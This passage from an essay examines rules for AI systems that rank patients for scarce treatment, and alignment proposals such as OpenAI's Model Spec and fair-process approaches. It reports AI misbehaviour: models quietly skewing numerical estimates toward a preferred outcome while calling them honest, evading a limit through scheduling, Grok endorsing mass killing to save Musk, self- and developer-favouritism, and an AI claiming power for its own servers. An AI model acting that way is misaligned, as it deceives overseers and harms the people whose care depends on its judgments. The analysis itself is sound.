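None of the six rules depends on how many people share the 30 life-years, so a supporter of limited aggregation would have to discard the tiny benefits before applying any of them.

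### Excluded traits come back

Suppose the hospital chooses the direct-only rule and deletes patients' jobs from its records. Jobs may still affect the scores if the software learned from doctors' past decisions. Say that doctors used to treat 80% of professionals but only 40% of other patients who were equally sick. In one postcode 70% of patients are professionals, and in another 20% are. A model that sees the postcode but not the job will learn the average for each area:

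0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

A cleaner in the first area now benefits from her neighbors' jobs, while a lawyer in the second is put at a disadvantage by his neighbors' jobs. Deleting the postcode as well may not help much, because insurance or income can carry similar information. The hospital could find the problem by comparing the scores of equally sick patients with different jobs, but it would have to keep the job data it had tried to remove.

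A model that predicts survival instead of copying doctors has a related problem because, as Jain and colleagues note, life expectancy partly reflects people's past treatment and insurance. If A's 10 years exceed B's 8 because A has always had better care, every rule in the table counts that advantage in A's favor.

A model can also evade a limit by skewing its estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

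In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept lowering its guess about the number of spots per giraffe until the total reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A Qwen model given a similar bet openly discussed aiming for an estimate that would benefit the good cause.

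A model that favored B could do the same thing under the direct-only rule by raising its estimate of her own gain from 8 years to just over 10. The hospital's records would show no breach of the rule. Betley and colleagues found that the biases were often small, and they didn't test high-stakes decisions. But a small bias is enough to change which patient gets priority when their expected gains are only two years apart.

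The hospital could also adapt their method to check whether the model's prognosis changes when the medical facts stay the same but the patient's job and family differ. Better still, it could have a separate system estimate the prognosis without any information about the patient's usefulness.

### When a limit is only an obstacle

An AI's motive for evading a limit depends on how its designers build in the limit. They might keep total welfare as the goal and add a penalty for breaking the rule. If the penalty equals 20 life-years, the AI will break the rule and treat B, because doing so gains 28 life-years.

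A flat prohibition is stricter, but the AI may have other ways to reach the same result. If it also schedules appointments, it could book B for the day the treatment arrives and A for a week later. B would then get the treatment without the AI ever ranking B above A, because the two would never be on the same list.

The alternative is to change the AI's goal. An AI that aims for the highest capped score gains nothing from the 29 life-years that the cap excludes, so it has no reason to look for a way around the cap. It might still exploit mistakes in how the hospital measures the score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback processes. Developers also have to instill the goal indirectly, by rewarding behavior that fits it, so a model that behaves well in training may have learned a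 slightly different goal.

### The same error everywhere

Hospitals that share one model, or funders that share one score, will make the same mistakes about the same people. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the same vendor for automated hiring. They measure the danger by the "systemic exclusion rate", the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down.

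Suppose B needs a drug, then a place in rehabilitation, then an adapted apartment, and each time competes with someone like A. If all three systems use the capped rule and the same estimates, B loses every time. If each system runs its own weighted lottery with an independent draw, her chance of losing all three is (10/19)³, or about 15%. If the three systems reused one random number, that chance would be 10/19, or about 53%.

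A lottery spreads the effect of an error without correcting it. If every system underestimates B's benefit, her odds are too low in every draw. But a lottery avoids treating a tiny difference in a doubtful estimate as decisive. In one standard census dataset that Jain and colleagues discuss, 95% of people shared their recorded features with both high earners and low earners. Ranking these people strictly by predicted income would make distinctions that the data can't support.

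### Ranking its maker, or itself, first

An AI that gives priority to people it expects to do more good could make the self-serving mistake of ranking its own developers highest. In late 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whom it would sacrifice to save Musk. Landymore reports in *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet* that Grok said it would kill all 16 million of the world's Jews to preserve Musk's brain, on the "utilitarian" grounds that his long-term impact on billions of people outweighed the loss. It set its limit at about half the world's population, or 4.1 billion people. In another answer, about a self-driving car, the limit was a billion.

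Nothing supported either figure. Both came from assigning one man an enormous expected effect on everyone else, which the maximizer's formula allows. Under the direct-only rule his life would count as one life, and with a cap of 1 life-year it would count for only slightly more.

These answers to provocative questions weren't stable. When Gizmodo tried the question for *Grok Would Still Choose Killing All Jews Over Destroying Elon Musk’s Brain* (2025), Grok chose to destroy Musk's brain instead. It gave the same answer when told that this would destroy Grok too, and called itself "replaceable".

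More systematic tests also find favoritism. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. When GPT-4o had no information about which model it was, it showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. It favored GPT in 94% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and Gemini in more than 99% when told it was Gemini. So the model favored whichever system it was told it was, even when that was false.

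Matching words is very different from allocating medicine, and GPT-4o is an old model. But Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference in evaluations of job candidates. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a related bias. When models screened the résumés of equally qualified candidates, they tended to prefer people with positive attitudes to AI over skeptics.

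Newer models differ in whether they favor their own developers. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

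A welfare-maximizing AI could favor itself even if it gives its own identity no special weight. Suppose that during a power cut, a hospital's generator can run either the AI's servers or ventilators for ten patients. The AI expects its advice to save 100 lives before the power returns, so it asks for the electricity. If doctors using printed guidelines would save 95 of those people anyway, the servers add only 5 lives and the ventilators should come first. The AI should consider how replaceable it is, just as it would for a surgeon, but if it overrates its own advice, it will underestimate how many people would be saved without it.

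Institutions deal with this problem by making people withdraw from decisions in which they have a stake. A hospital could similarly stop an AI from scoring its owners, its developer's employees or its own need for resources, and have someone else make those decisions. This would be a sensible addition to any of the six rules. It also fits the view in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors itself or its developer at the expense of users or society.

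### OpenAI's mission and its models' goals

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. A model that adopted this mission as its own goal might have a reason to rank people by their expected impact. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, tells models not to adopt the mission as a goal. They should consider it when a rule is unclear, but "never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity" unless someone with the authority explicitly instructs them to.

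OpenAI's models follow a chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, followed by its other system-level rules, the instructions of the application's developer and those of the user. Defaults that context can override come last. A section called "No other objectives", added in September 2025 according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, forbids models from pursuing any other goals. Its examples include earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, accumulating computing power and enforcing morality.

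OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It also argues that greater intelligence won't remove the need for written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. People can criticize published rules and use them to check whether a model is behaving as intended.

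This would stop a model from secretly moving B up a waiting list because it had decided that B's baking would benefit humanity. It doesn't settle what the model should do if a hospital tells it to rank patients by usefulness. The hospital's instructions would have a developer's authority, and OpenAI wants to give developers broad freedom. But the *Model Spec* rules out using models for "targeted or scaled exclusion" and lists violating laws among the things its basic rules should prevent. A hospital could argue that its ranking was neither exclusionary nor illegal, so the *Model Spec* leaves much of the decision to the hospital rather than the model.

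It also leaves OpenAI in charge of the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone, and describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world whose disagreements led to some changes. The survey is a modest step toward that goal, since OpenAI still decides what to ask and which answers to adopt. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

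### Principles from a fair process

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, wants the process of choosing a rule to justify it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral principles.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticize two common proposals, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither gives enough guidance when several people are affected. If a hospital's AI must choose between patients A and B, "be helpful" doesn't settle which one to help, and A may object to the hospital's intentions. Both proposals also leave out the requirement that an AI's operation be justifiable to the people it affects. Gabriel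 and Keeling would align AI with principles that come from fair processes, and they expect the principles to vary with the context.

One way to make a process fair is to use Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that it is easier for people to publicly evaluate a principle than a huge dataset of separate choices.

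But the veil doesn't select one of the six rules by itself. Suppose B's 30 life-years would go to three people, ten each. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people involved could expect 7.6 years if B gets the treatment and 2 if A does, so they would choose B. Someone who cared only about the worst position would be indifferent, since at least one person gets nothing either way. Self-favoring rankings are easier to rule out behind the veil, because few people would agree to put an AI's developers first without knowing whether they would be among them.

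A fair process also requires deciding how much say each person gets. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies Broome's theory of fairness to Gabriel's proposal. Under this approach, patients who need the treatment could have more influence over the rule than the general public.

### Agreements people could accept

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems act on the agreements that the people affected would reach under ideal conditions. Working out such an agreement every time would take too long, so the AI would use quicker methods when they were good enough. It could simulate a negotiation for a difficult case and follow an established rule for a familiar one.

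They suggest measuring the quality of an agreement by multiplying everyone's gains together:

∏ Δuᵢ(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is person i's gain from arrangement x, compared with having no agreement. The AI would choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

Multiplying gives very different results from adding. If the hospital simply treats A, B gains nothing and the product is zero. It is also zero if the hospital simply treats B. But a lottery gives both of them an expected gain. If A's chance is p, the product is

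10p × 8(1 − p),

which is highest when p is one-half. Bargaining between A and B alone would therefore lead to a plain coin toss, even though A has more to gain.

Each person who depends on B adds another factor of (1 − p). With n such people, the product is highest when A's chance is 1/(n + 2). If three people share B's 30 life-years, A's chance is one in five. For the surgeon with five patients, A's chance is one in seven, as in the proportional lottery that Brock considered.

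But the odds don't depend on how much each person gains. If B's recovery gave a million people 16 minutes each, A's chance would fall to about one in a million. People who worry about tiny benefits outweighing a life would find this no better than the maximizer's rule. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one option and allow for others, including Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject.

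One of their shortcuts also brings the AI closer to maximizing total welfare. When negotiation is impractical, the AI could use agreed weights for each person's welfare and choose the option with the highest total. They say a reasonable default might be to weight everyone equally, which would give the table's rule of counting everything.

They tested the general idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. Half were easy, in that following the usual rule gave the right answer, and half were hard, in that breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models that reasoned from rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two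 methods came out in between.

The results provide little evidence about scarce treatments. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers by asking what a negotiation would produce, so simulated negotiation's success isn't surprising. In the hard cases, the person whom the rule protected would probably agree to waive it, but A has no reason to agree to die so that B's employees can keep their jobs. An AI that simulated A's consent would attribute to A an agreement that A might never make. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a comment on the proposal, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version based on impartial deliberation, which would depend less on what each side could bargain for.

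### The cost of every limit

A maximizer would object to all these proposals that a limit lowers the expected total whenever it changes a decision, and is pointless if it never does. In the case of A and B, the direct-only rule gives up 28 life-years. A health system that made 1,000 such choices a year would give up 28,000 life-years that people as real as A would otherwise have lived.

The maximizer's estimates may be wrong, and a simple rule may avoid some of the resulting harm. This reason for using a rule gets weaker as prediction improves, but two others would apply even to an AI that predicted perfectly.

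The first way is to account for moral uncertainty. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 60% chance that maximizing welfare is right and a 40% chance that choosing B for her usefulness wrongs A. If that wrong would be as bad as losing 50 life-years, the expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which exceeds the expected gain of 0.6 × 28 = 16.8, so the designer should favor A. If the wrong would be only as bad as losing 30 life-years, the expected loss is 12 and the designer should favor B.

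So uncertainty supports some limit, but not one that holds however much good is lost. Nobody knows how to convert a wrong into life-years, and the theory that assigns the largest numbers tends to determine the choice. If B's recovery were worth 3,000 life-years to other people, even a designer who mostly rejected maximization might have to choose her. Some philosophers therefore imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain. The delegates might agree to count impact in emergencies and ignore it the rest of the time.

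A maximizer who answers that our sense of fairness is only a product of evolution has to explain why the belief that welfare matters equally, whoever has it, isn't open to the same doubt. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this sort of reasoning raises problems even for stating what it means to align AI with values.

The second answer concerns legitimacy, or who has the right to impose a rule on people who disagree with it. Even if a developer were right that hospitals should count all the good a patient is expected to do, that wouldn't give the developer the right to decide this for patients in a hundred countries. According to MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that three current methods don't give a model's morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy: crowdsourcing moral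 judgments, training models on human feedback and giving models a written constitution.

A maximizer can object that a legitimate process may choose a rule that lets more people die, and people who support such a process have to accept that it may. They also have to accept that it might choose to count all predicted effects, direct and indirect, unless they think some rules are unjust whoever adopts them. Counting only direct benefits is not a neutral default, because it also determines who lives.

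The people who would lose most from a limit on using predicted impact may be absent when the rule is made. A can join a patients' group and argue against ranking by usefulness, but the five people who will need the surgeon next month don't know that yet, so a fair process would have to appoint someone to speak for them.
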